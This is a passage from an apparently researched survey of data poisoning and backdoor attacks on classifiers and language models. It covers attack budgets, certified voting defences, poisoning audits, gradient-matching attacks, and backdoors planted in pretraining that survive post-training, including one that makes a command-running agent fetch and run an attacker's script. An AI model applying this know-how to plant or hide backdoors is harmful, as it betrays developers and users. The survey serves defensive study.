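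Lu and colleagues then developed an attack called Gradient Canceling based on this condition and compared it with an older attack, TGDA. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points when the poison amounted to 3% of the clean data.

| Model and image set | TGDA | Gradient Canceling | Threshold τ for the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 2.8 | 23.0 | 1.15 |
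| Three-layer network, handwritten digits | 1.5 | 6.1 | 2.48 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 1.1 | 9.6 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 5.5 | 13.7 | 1.29 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 4.4 | 13.2 | 1.08 |

Both explanations are partly right. The older attack fell well short of what was possible, since the new attack did two to nine times as much damage with the same budget. But a threshold near 1 means the attacker needs about as many poisoned samples as clean ones to fully reach the target model.

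Lu and colleagues calculated these thresholds with the two-class formula because it matched their results better. The minimum they proved is about a quarter of the threshold for the ten-class datasets and an eleventh for TinyImageNet. These minimums amount to roughly 10% to 60% as much poison as clean data. Each threshold also applies to only one target model, so an attacker with less poison may still be able to produce another model that is bad enough.

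However, the experiments favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data and could use pixel values outside the normal range. When the researchers limited pixel values to the range of the clean images, the loss for the convolutional network fell from 9.6 to 5.9 points. A defence that removes samples with unusual gradients reduced it further, to 4.4.

Simple models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Logistic regression lost the most accuracy in the table, and the classifiers that Koh and colleagues attacked were also linear. Besides the spam filter, they poisoned a film-review classifier, and 3% poison raised its error from 12% to 29%. They also found that stronger regularisation, which is meant to limit the influence of any single sample, could make the attack more effective. A heavily regularised model is less able to fit the poisoned samples separately from the rest, so its fit is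 a compromise between the two and it misclassifies more of the clean data.

### Spare capacity and backdoors

The flexibility that protects a model's average accuracy also lets it learn a backdoor. Manoj and Blum, in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), describe a backdoored model as a combination of two classifiers, one that handles ordinary inputs correctly and one that handles inputs carrying the trigger.

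Manoj and Blum define a model class's memorisation capacity as the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that it can memorise on top of the correct classifier. A set is irrelevant if it plays no part in the ordinary data, as with photographs that carry an invented mark. They prove that if this capacity is above zero for the inputs a trigger can produce, a backdoor attack exists. If the capacity is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. If it is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success, which requires the model to stay accurate on clean data.

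A fraud filter that flags every payment above a single cutoff has no spare capacity of this kind. It cannot make an exception for payments of exactly 5,170 dollars without a second rule, and moving the cutoff would change its decisions on ordinary payments. A large neural network can learn many such exceptions without changing its ordinary decisions, so testing it on clean data, however thoroughly, can't rule out a backdoor.

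The capacity measures how many backdoors are possible, but not how many poisoned samples each one needs, so it doesn't give a poison budget. Developers still have reason to use models with spare capacity, since real data is also full of exceptions that a good model has to learn.

### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can guarantee that a small number of poisoned samples won't change a prediction by limiting how many models each sample can reach. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this for classifiers as follows:

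1. A hash function, which turns each sample into a number, assigns every training sample to one of k parts.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. To classify an input, all k models vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

The part a sample is assigned to depends only on the sample itself. If it depended on the sample's position in a list, inserting one sample near the top could shift all the others into different parts and affect every model. For the same reason, training on the same part must always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random seed.

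An inserted sample therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 for "stop sign". Each vote that an attacker flips takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The number of insertions that the prediction is sure to survive is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{700-300}{2}\right\rfloor=200$$

Flipping 200 votes produces a tie at 500 each. Ties go to whichever class comes first in a fixed order, so the exact figure is 200 if "stop sign" comes first and 199 if it doesn't. Even a unanimous vote among 1,000 models can't guarantee more than 500.

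Removing a sample counts as one change, the same as inserting one. Altering a sample counts as two, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may land in another. The 700-to-300 vote is therefore guaranteed to survive only about 100 altered samples.

The guarantee holds however the attacker designs the poison, even if the attacker knows the hash function. It is pessimistic because it assumes that each poisoned sample lands in a different part and is enough to flip the vote of the model trained on that part. It also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided that the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

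### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Partition voting gives a number of poisoned samples that a learner can definitely tolerate. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on what any defence could achieve. Take one input, and let n be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner can classify it correctly with a fixed, high probability. The conjecture is that in a training set of N samples, no defence can tolerate more than the order of

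$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned samples and still classify that input correctly. "The order of" means up to a constant factor, which the conjecture leaves open.

If N/n samples in a training set of N are poisoned, a random selection of n samples will contain about one of them. A learner that needs n samples to learn the task then has trouble finding a clean set to learn from. With 50,000 training samples and an input that takes 1,000 samples to learn, this requires on the order of 50 poisoned samples.

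Partition voting comes close to this limit. A developer can split N samples into N/n parts of n samples each and train a model on each part. Most of these models will get the input right, so an attacker must flip a fixed fraction of the N/n votes to change the result. If the conjecture is true and the voting models learn from as little data as possible, no other defence can do better by more than a constant factor.

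Wang and colleagues trained the voting models on randomly altered copies of the images, which helps a model learn from fewer originals. They could then split the data into more parts without losing accuracy. The number of poisoned samples the vote could tolerate roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a traffic-sign dataset.

The conjecture has proofs only in simplified settings. In one, each class is a single recognisable group of inputs, and the learner only has to find the label for each group. In another, the inputs have unrelated labels that the learner must memorise one by one. Wang and colleagues also present a result that matches the conjecture for classes that form round clouds of points. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists only the first two cases as rigorously proven.

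That caution seems justified. For the clouds of points, Wang and colleagues prove a minimum for n, but the true n could be larger, which would make the conjectured dose smaller than the one their attack uses. When labels are noisy, the conjectured dose can also fall far below what an attacker needs. Suppose 51% of the samples of some input carry one label and 49% the other. A learner needs roughly 2,500 clean samples to be fairly sure which label is more common. In a set of a million such samples, N/n is 400, but an attacker would have to relabel about 10,000 to remove the majority. This gap widens as the split gets closer to even, so no constant factor can account for it. The conjecture is therefore more convincing for inputs with a clear right answer.

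It also assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete samples as well as insert them. A web author can't delete other people's pages, so a defence might tolerate somewhat more poisoned samples from a web author.

An attack with enough poisoned samples to corrupt the prediction on one test input won't necessarily corrupt many others. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* points out that different test inputs may require different poisoned samples, and one set may not affect them all. This is another reason indiscriminate attacks need larger budgets than targeted ones.

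### Rare subjects

The conjecture is most worrying for subjects that few people write about. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and one in ten million, or 100 in total, discusses a small-town mayor. A learner would need about ten million random documents to get one about the mayor, so n is at least about ten million and N/n is at most about 100. The dose is therefore no larger than the number of genuine documents on the subject, up to a constant factor.

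Adding unrelated text doesn't help the learner tolerate more poisoned samples, because N and n rise together. More genuine text about the mayor would help, as would a learner that could work out the right answer from text on other subjects. This supports measuring an attacker's budget against the clean data on the same subject instead of the whole corpus.

Experiments with unevenly sized classes point in a similar direction. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a fixed number of poisoned images to plant a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits, and the backdoor succeeded more often as they made some digits rarer. The evidence is indirect, because the attack relabelled rare digits as the most common one and so benefited from the model's existing bias towards common answers. Three existing detection methods also got worse as the imbalance grew. One found 88% of the poisoned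 images when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, and none when it was 200 times the size.

### What the guarantees cost

Partition voting lowers accuracy mainly because each model is trained on so little data. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi. The tolerance is the largest number of insertions or deletions at which the vote still guarantees a correct answer for half of the test images.

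| Image set | Training images | Parts | Tolerance | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |

On digit recognition, an easy task, the vote tolerates poison amounting to 0.7–0.8% of the training set with a modest loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it tolerates nine poisoned images out of 50,000, and accuracy is only 70%, compared with about 95% for the ordinary ResNet-18 that Lu and colleagues trained. Splitting the data further lowers both accuracy and the number of poisoned images tolerated, because the individual models become too weak to agree. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger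 guarantees by using each sample to train several models in a planned pattern, which makes better use of scarce data.

The guarantee is much stronger against an attacker who can change only labels, because every model can learn from all the images without their labels and needs its own part only for the labels. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with an accuracy of 89%. It would suit a developer who trusts the images but not the annotators.

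Training this many models takes less computation than one might expect, because each model sees only a fraction of the data. The 50 models for CIFAR-10 took about 75 minutes in total to train on one graphics processor. The heavier computation comes at prediction time, because every prediction requires running all the models.

None of these guarantees extends to pretraining a language model. They apply to classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels, and even in 2026 Lin and colleagues used only images to test their guarantee for detecting poisoned samples before training. Models could vote on each next token, but a guarantee for one token doesn't cover a whole answer, because later tokens depend on earlier ones.

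A thousand models, each trained on a thousandth of the data, would also be far less capable than a single model trained on all of it. The largest model in the 250-document experiments had 13 billion parameters. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, each share of its training data would be enough for a model with only 13 million.

In principle, though, the vote would work well against that backdoor, because the 250 poisoned documents could reach at most 250 of the 1,000 models and the rest would be trained without the trigger. A developer could also assign documents to parts by website, so that one malicious site affected only one model however many pages it published. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that a suitable learner can withstand poison whose share shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. The experiments with 250 documents don't contradict this, because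 ordinary training isn't such a learner.

### Measuring how much poison a pipeline resists

Developers for whom a guarantee is impractical can still measure how easily their model learns a backdoor. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) proposes an audit in which developers poison their own training data with a backdoor designed to be easy to learn, train models with increasing amounts of poison, and record how often the backdoor works. The "resistance point" is roughly the poisoning rate at which the backdoor reaches half of its maximum success rate.

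The test backdoor uses a trigger that covers 5% of the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a larger trigger would be pointless, since an attacker who can alter that much of an input can usually fool an unpoisoned model. More realistic backdoors should therefore need more poison. On CIFAR-10, four other backdoors did, with resistance points from 0.018% to 0.256%, against 0.006% for the test backdoor.

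The audit can also help choose training settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of random noise in the labels. The table shows the resistance point before and after a search for settings that balance resistance and accuracy, with the equivalent number of samples in brackets.

| Dataset | Training samples | Before | After | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 0.035% (21) | 0.120% (72) | 92.7% to 90.5% |
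| CelebA (smiling or not) | 162,770 | 0.031% (50) | 0.121% (197) | 92.8% to 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.006% (3) | 0.032% (16) | 89.3% to 86.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 1,281,167 | 0.004% (51) | 0.010% (128) | 57.9% to 54.6% |
| RTE (pairs of sentences) | 2,490 | 0.402% (10) | 1.566% (39) | 70.2% to 68.9% |

Three poisoned images were enough on CIFAR-10 before the search. Across the five datasets, the resistance points differ by a factor of 100 as percentages but only 17 as numbers of samples. The tasks and models also differ, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the finding that a backdoor needs a certain number of samples more than a certain share. (For FashionMNIST, the paper's text gives a resistance point of 0.27%, which conflicts with the 0.035% in its results.)

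Making a model slightly more resistant reduces its accuracy only a little, but large gains in resistance reduce it much more. Raising the resistance point on CIFAR-10 about tenfold lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, and raising it a hundredfold lowered it by 42. The resistant settings also hurt performance on rare classes. With 90% of the cat pictures removed from the training set, the resistant model was worse at recognising cats than the ordinary one. A learner that ignores a few odd samples will also ignore some genuine ones, since it has no simple way to tell rare genuine samples from poisoned ones.

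The audit's result is an upper limit on what a pipeline can tolerate, since it shows that a given amount of poison is enough for at least one backdoor, while a certificate is a lower limit. An attack the auditors didn't think of might need less poison, so a high resistance point is encouraging but not a guarantee. Developers can still compare the resistance point with the amount one contributor could supply, and it gives them a reason to set quotas below that point.

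Repeating pretraining dozens of times is infeasible for a large language model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 27 models for each audit and several hundred more to search for better settings. A developer could audit small models instead, and the result might apply to larger ones if the number of poisoned samples stays about the same as models grow. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested only classifiers, so that assumption would need checking for each kind of backdoor.

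## What the attacker must know and what it may change

A developer who audits a training pipeline with a test backdoor knows everything about that pipeline. Outside attackers know far less, and how much this hampers them depends on what they can change. An attacker who can only slightly change correctly labelled samples needs a surrogate model that closely resembles the victim's, while one who can write whatever they like may need to know almost nothing about the victim.

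### The parts of the attacker's knowledge

An attacker could know any of these parts of a pipeline:

- the other training data, either the actual samples or similar ones
- the features, meaning the properties of each input that the model receives, such as the permissions an app requests (the nearest equivalent for a language model is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens)
- the architecture, meaning the type and layout of the model
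- the training procedure, including the learning rate, the order of the samples and any random alterations to them
- the final weights, which is another name for the trained parameters

A data provider can't know the final weights, because they don't exist until the developer has trained on the poisoned samples. At best, the attacker has the weights of a similar model or, if the developer is updating an existing model, that model's weights before the update. Hong and colleagues work from a similar list and call attackers white-box if they know every item at least partially, though many other researchers would call those attackers gray-box.

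*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more precise description, the FAIL framework, which rates an attacker on Features, Algorithm, Instances and Leverage. The first three concern what the attacker knows. "Algorithm" covers the architecture, training procedure and weights, and "Instances" means the training samples the attacker has. "Leverage" is the set of features the attacker can change.

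Suciu and colleagues tested the framework on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. The attacker wanted the detector to classify one particular malicious app as benign and could add up to 425 poisoned apps, about 0.5% of the training set. The attacker first tested each set of poisoned apps on a surrogate model and used only those that worked there. The researchers simulated 1,717 such attacks at each level of knowledge.

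| What the attacker lacked | Success on the surrogate | Success on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 50% | 50% |
| The detector's training settings | 38% | 35% |
| The learning algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| 90% of the training apps | 69% | 27% |
| 40% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| 80% of the features | 79% | 3% |

An attacker who doesn't know the training settings and one who doesn't know 40% of the features are both gray-box, but the first succeeded almost three times as often. The second would also have greatly overestimated its success, because 77% of its attacks worked on the surrogate and only 12% worked on the real detector. A real attacker can't discover that gap until the developer has trained the model.

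Missing knowledge mattered much less when the same team attacked an image classifier. The success rate stayed between 62% and 71%, compared with 70% for the white-box attacker. But the attacker in that test had more control than most data providers have. It added poison while the developer was updating a trained network, and could fill whole batches with it.

Limiting the attacker's leverage made attacks on Drebin less successful. A fully informed attacker succeeded 32% of the time instead of 50% when it could change only the features in an app's manifest, the file that lists the app's permissions and components. Those features were about 40% of the total. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, partly from Twitter posts. The attacker could post on Twitter but couldn't edit the official vulnerability databases, and succeeded in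 only 6% of cases.

### Witches' Brew and gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* has become a standard example of a gray-box attack with a budget under 1%. The attacker wants an image classifier to misclassify one particular picture, for instance to label a certain photograph of an otter as a Labrador. They know the victim's architecture but not its starting parameters, the batch order, or the random crops and flips (data augmentation) that the victim will apply to the images.

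The attacker can alter a small share of the training images but not their labels. It can change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most ε, usually 8 or 16. A person would still give the altered images the same labels, so this is a clean-label attack.

Without these limits the attacker could just add the otter picture to the training set with the label "Labrador". Training would then push the model directly towards the error. Since that isn't allowed, the attacker adjusts the permitted images until training on them pushes the model in nearly the same direction. This is gradient matching:

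$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{t}),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The left side is the gradient that the otter picture x^t would produce if it carried the wrong label y^adv. The right side is the average gradient of the P poisoned images, each of which is an ordinary image x_i with a slight change Δ_i and the correct label y_i. If the two gradients point the same way, every step that helps the victim's model fit the poisoned images also moves it towards giving the otter the wrong label. The researchers matched only the direction because the size of gradients varies greatly during training.

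The attacker computes the match on one trained surrogate, so the attack could fail if the match does not hold at the many other parameter settings the victim's model passes through during training. When the researchers tracked the gradients of a poisoned model, the average gradient pointed partly towards the intended error throughout training, whereas ordinary training of a clean model pushed away from it.

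*Witches' Brew* reports that altering 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 with ε = 16 produced the chosen error 90% of the time, across ten target pictures and eight newly trained models for each. An earlier attack, *MetaPoison* (2020), reached 42.5% in the same comparison. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images, altering 0.05% of them with ε = 8 succeeded 80% of the time. Only one victim model was trained per target there, so 80% means eight targets out of ten. Designing the ImageNet poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, with a publicly available model as the surrogate.

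These budgets are larger than they look because all the poisoned images come from one class, the one the attacker wants the victim to predict. An ImageNet class has about 1,281 images on average, so a budget of 0.05% is about half a class, and 0.1%, which the researchers also used, is about a whole class. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the dataset is a tenth of a class. An outsider could struggle to poison even that many images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues ran an image search for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, no website supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results, and most of the leading sites supplied fewer than ten.

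The attacker also knows more than the description suggests, because the ImageNet surrogate was trained on the same clean dataset that the victim would use. In terms of the FAIL framework, the attack assumes the attacker knows little about the training procedure but a great deal about the instances.

Success also depends heavily on the target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching with a 1% poison budget on 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, trying to get each picture misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked in all eight trials for 59% of the 900 pairs of picture and target class, but less than 40% of the time for 17% of them. Pictures that a clean model classified correctly and consistently throughout training were generally the hardest to attack.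 An attacker who cares about one specific picture could therefore face much worse odds than the average.

### What happens when the surrogate is wrong

Xu and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge, because attacks designed on a surrogate model lose much of their strength when the victim's model is different. The main evidence for this is a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, who rebuilt the original tests of four attacks on image classifiers and then changed one condition at a time. Each figure in the table is the success rate over 100 trials.

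| Attack | Original conditions | Standard training | Changes capped at ε = 8 | Unfamiliar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 12% | 80% | 16% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 86% | 1% | 10% | 86% |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 69% | 11% | 59% | 2% |

"Standard training" here means training with the most common optimisation method and random crops and flips. The paper's main text gives 19% for Convex Polytope in that column, but its appendix gives 12%. The Clean-Label Backdoor shows no drop in the last column only because its original test already used different architectures for the surrogate and the victim.

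These changes were ordinary choices that a developer might make without thinking about poisoning, yet each attack failed badly under at least one of them. Some of the original tests had also used obviously distorted poisoned images, including an unrecognisable cat, although the attacks' designers described them as clean-label.

The attacker may also need to know exactly how the target will look. Flipping the target image horizontally cut Feature Collision's success rate from 92% to 7% and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 40%. Someone who wants a camera to misread their own car can't choose the angle or the light in advance. A backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker adds the trigger to whatever input the model receives.

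Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran six attacks under the same rules. The attacker had a ResNet-18 surrogate and could alter 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with a perturbation limit of ε = 8. The victims trained models from scratch with three architectures, including ResNet-18. Five attacks succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials on average. *Witches' Brew* averaged 26%, but its success rate varied with the victim's architecture, from 45% on ResNet-18 to 25% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. The *Witches' Brew* paper itself reports 36% for MobileNet-V2 and the same figures for the other two.

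Knowing the victim's network made a bigger difference when the victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 85% of the time if the attacker had that exact network, and 8.5% if the victim used a different one. With pictures from a larger set of classes, the rates were 100% and 10.5%.

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can design the poison on several surrogate models at once. Using two models of each of three architectures, *Witches' Brew* raised its success rate on VGG11 from 8% to 35% and kept it at 38% or more on the others. This helps an attacker who has a shortlist of likely architectures, but it doesn't show that the poison would work on an architecture missing from the list. *MetaPoison* found some transfer between very different architectures without mixing them during design, but poison designed on VGG13 worked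 much less well on ResNet20 than poison designed on ResNet20 did on VGG13.

A test on a commercial service came closer to a black-box attack. *Witches' Brew* used a poisoned version of ImageNet, with 0.1% of the images altered to attack a single target, on Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model for the customer without revealing its architecture. The wrong class became the model's first choice in one of five runs and was among its top five choices in every run. The poison clearly had an effect, but five runs on one target are too few to give a reliable success rate. The test also had to allow image changes of up to ε = 32, two to four times the limit in the paper's main ImageNet tests.

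### Trading knowledge for freedom

The commercial test illustrates a more general pattern, in which an attacker that can make larger changes to a picture needs to know less about the network. A small change affects training only through details of how a particular kind of network processes it, so the attacker needs a good surrogate to find those details. A large change can directly contain what the attacker wants the model to learn. *Witches' Brew* describes the limiting case, where the changes have no cap. The best poison is then a copy of the target picture, whose gradient matches the desired one at every setting of the parameters, so the attacker needs no surrogate to make it.

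*Imperio* (2024) gives some evidence that an attacker who can change labels doesn't need to know the victim's architecture. The researchers used one architecture to train a generator that turns written instructions into trigger patterns for images, then used the generator to poison 5% of the training samples for a victim with a different architecture. The trigger worked at least 92.8% of the time for instructions the generator was trained on. Hardly any of the clean-label attacks transferred so well, but 5% is a large budget and the attacker could change the labels.

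Small changes help the attacker conceal the poison. In one test of *Witches' Brew*, a filter for unusual images removed about 248 poisoned pictures and 252 clean ones, which was slightly better than chance. Suciu and colleagues checked whether poisoned apps would keep the label the attacker needed. They altered 11,847 apps that antivirus tools considered harmless, and 89% still passed as harmless. The attacker would have lost the other 11% or, worse, had them enter the training set as examples of malware.

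The clean-label limit has no close equivalent in pretraining a language model. Somebody has to label an image, but a model that learns to predict the next token takes both the input and the desired output from the same text. Whoever writes a web page therefore controls what image researchers would call the label. Crawlers, filters and moderators limit the author because they may reject the page, but they don't correct the "label".

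This is probably why attackers have needed so little knowledge to backdoor language models. Writing the documents in the 250-document experiments did not require computing gradients, and the English-to-German backdoor worked even in GPT-3.5-turbo, whose weights OpenAI has not published. The backdoor for command-running models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also required no knowledge of the pipeline.

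An attacker who doesn't know the learning rate still can't plan the poison budget well. No one has compared restricted and unrestricted poison on the same language model. The contrast above is mostly between images and text, and between single targets and triggers. It supports the idea that an attacker with more freedom over the poison needs less knowledge, but it is little help in estimating how much less.

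A recent result suggests that poison for language models can be hard to notice and can work across different models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapts subliminal learning, in which lists of numbers taught a model to answer in German. That effect had previously required the model that produced the data and the model trained on it to start from the same parameters. *Phantom Transfer* reports an attack that works regardless of which models are used for either role. The attack also worked despite 11 defences that act on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample.

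If the result holds widely, it makes the trade-off considerably weaker. The attacker would still need a model to produce the poisoned samples, but that model wouldn't have to resemble the victim's, and the samples wouldn't have to state openly what the attacker wants the victim's model to learn. The attack could also plant behaviour that appears only after the model receives a password.

### Committing before training

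A data provider has to finish the poisoned samples before the developer trains on them. Hong and colleagues describe an attacker who prepares the samples in advance and can choose how many to add, and whether to add them at the start or during a later update, but can't change the training process. The developer may later change the architecture, tokenizer, filters or learning rate, and the attacker can't revise samples that the developer has already downloaded. A web page posted today might be used to train a model designed two years from now.

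*Witches' Brew* shows how much one choice the developer makes after the poison is designed can matter. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time when neither side used random crops and flips. Success fell to 32.5% when the developer used them and the attacker hadn't prepared for it, but rose to 91% when the attacker applied similar crops and flips while designing the poison. Moving first is a serious handicap only if the developer does something the attacker hasn't anticipated, and an attacker can expect crops and flips because they are routine.

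A developer could make less predictable changes, but some of them greatly reduce the model's accuracy. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of each sample and adds random noise to the gradients, reduced the success rate of *Witches' Brew* to below 15%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 20 percentage points.

Filtering takes fewer resources, and the developer can do it long after the attacker has finished. TraceGuard, the filter for captioned images, is designed to stop an attacker who knows the victim's architecture, where the developer collects data and all public defences. The defender knows neither the attack nor its target. Li and colleagues still removed most of the poison in their main tests, but when they tested attackers who knew exactly how the filter worked, some of the attacks got past it. Developers who keep using a public filter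 for years lose the advantage of moving second, because later attackers can design around it.

The delay also helps developers only if they use it to look for poison. They could start with the inputs that are easiest to attack, which Xu and colleagues propose estimating from a clean model alone. But a developer who suspects poisoning may not have a model they know is clean. An attacker who fails against one model may still succeed against a later one, because the same pages can remain online for the next developer to collect.

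### Whether open data recipes help attackers

Some developers publish their data recipes: the sources, the filters and the proportions in which they mix the data. An attacker can use a recipe to learn which websites are worth posting on, and can test a text against the published filters before posting it. Experiments give some support for keeping such details secret. The attack on Drebin succeeded half the time when the attacker had full knowledge, 21–29% of the time when the attacker had only similar apps rather than the real training set, and at most 12% of the time when some features were secret. Suciu and colleagues concluded that keeping features secret was the most promising protection for that kind of detector.

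Secrecy did little to protect their image classifier, however, and would probably do even less against freely written poison text, because an attacker who can write it without a surrogate model doesn't benefit from a better surrogate. Graf and colleagues had access to the filters, but it didn't help them much when they tried to improve their planted comments. Knowing the data sources is probably more useful than knowing the rest of the training recipe, but anyone can guess that a language model's developer will collect Wikipedia, GitHub and large public crawls.

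The benefits of openness for defenders are easier to identify. Because some pipelines are open, outside researchers could estimate how often a planted comment survives, find a tarpit page in a released corpus, and check Wikipedia's actual share of the training data. Outsiders cannot do any of this for a company's private pipeline, and the company's own staff may not think to try.

Openness about data won't expose every attack. Draganov and colleagues report that even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker placed the poison can't filter it out, and they recommend examining the trained model as well. Publishing the weights would let outsiders help examine it. For example, one of Xu and colleagues' measures needs only a model's weights and the input to be protected. But the weights would also give an attacker a better surrogate, as the public ImageNet models did for *Witches' Brew*.

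No study seems to have compared attacks on the same language model with and without a published recipe, so whether to publish is a matter of judgement. The present evidence favours publishing, at least for pretraining data, where the simplest attacks need the least knowledge. Developers can reduce the risk further by waiting until they have finished collecting data. The recipe then comes too late to help anyone poison that model, though it may help against a successor built in the same way. Developers have better reason to keep their plans secret, such as the date of the next crawl or a filter they are about to introduce.

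## Poison present only during pretraining

If an attacker can poison only the pretraining data, the planted behaviour must survive the clean text that comes later in pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The attacker controls none of these stages and usually doesn't know what the developer will use in them.

How well planted behaviour survives post-training evidently depends on what the attacker plants and how. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model still issued an attacker's command after three stages of clean post-training. In another, a planted preference had nearly vanished after one stage, and it faded most in the larger models. It isn't yet clear whether persistence generally grows or shrinks with model size.

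### The first tests, at 0.1%

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran the first tests of whether pretraining poison survives post-training. Assuming the 0.1% budget, they pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma. They then gave each model clean supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers without a separate scoring model.

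Zhang and colleagues planted four kinds of behaviour in separate models. The attacker could not choose when the poison appeared in training and did not know the models' architecture or tokenizer. The poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five existing models, none of which matched the format the developer later used.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | After clean post-training |
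|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Persisted |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Favouring one product, or one false claim, over another | No | Persisted as a bias |

An effect counted as persistent if the post-trained model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one, so "persisted" covers both near-certain gibberish output and a moderate bias.

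The attack failed with harmful requests, but post-training had not erased the trigger's effect. When the trigger was present, the poisoned model often produced incoherent text, while the unpoisoned model answered normally. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which received about 5% of OLMo's usual training, may have been too weak to produce a coherent harmful answer. A more capable model might have kept the backdoor in a usable form.

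They tested lower rates only for the gibberish attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000. This agrees fairly well with the 250-document study, where about 168,000 poisoned tokens were too few and 420,000 were enough. But that study tested its models before post-training, so the effect of 420,000 tokens might not have survived post-training.

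Only the prompt-repeating attack clearly worked better on larger models. On the smallest model, it worked slightly less well than giving an unpoisoned model a hand-written request to reveal its prompt, but on the larger models it worked better. All five models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest. The smaller models were therefore trained more thoroughly for their size, which could also explain any effect of size in these runs.

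### A backdoor in a model that runs commands

An attacker can gain more from poisoning a model that runs commands on a user's computer than from poisoning a chatbot. The backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* uses a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the harm can change after the model is trained.

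The researchers pretrained three models with the Qwen3 architecture, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. The attacker could add documents to this text but knew nothing about the model, the rest of the data, the post-training or the format of the finished agent. Clean post-training then had three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about command-line work or code.
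2. DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could score automatically.

One study compared two kinds of trigger. A rare string doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker must later place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. An ordinary string can appear without the attacker's help. For this kind, the study used file paths containing a certain company's name, which a user might well mention in a request.

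They also compared two designs for the poisoned documents. Demonstrations were invented chats in which the trigger appeared and the model replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary technical prose that stated the link between the trigger and the command as fact.

The researchers ran the model 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts. The table gives results for declarations at a 0.1% poisoning rate after all three stages of post-training. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

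| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with the command at least once in 32 tries | Share of single tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |
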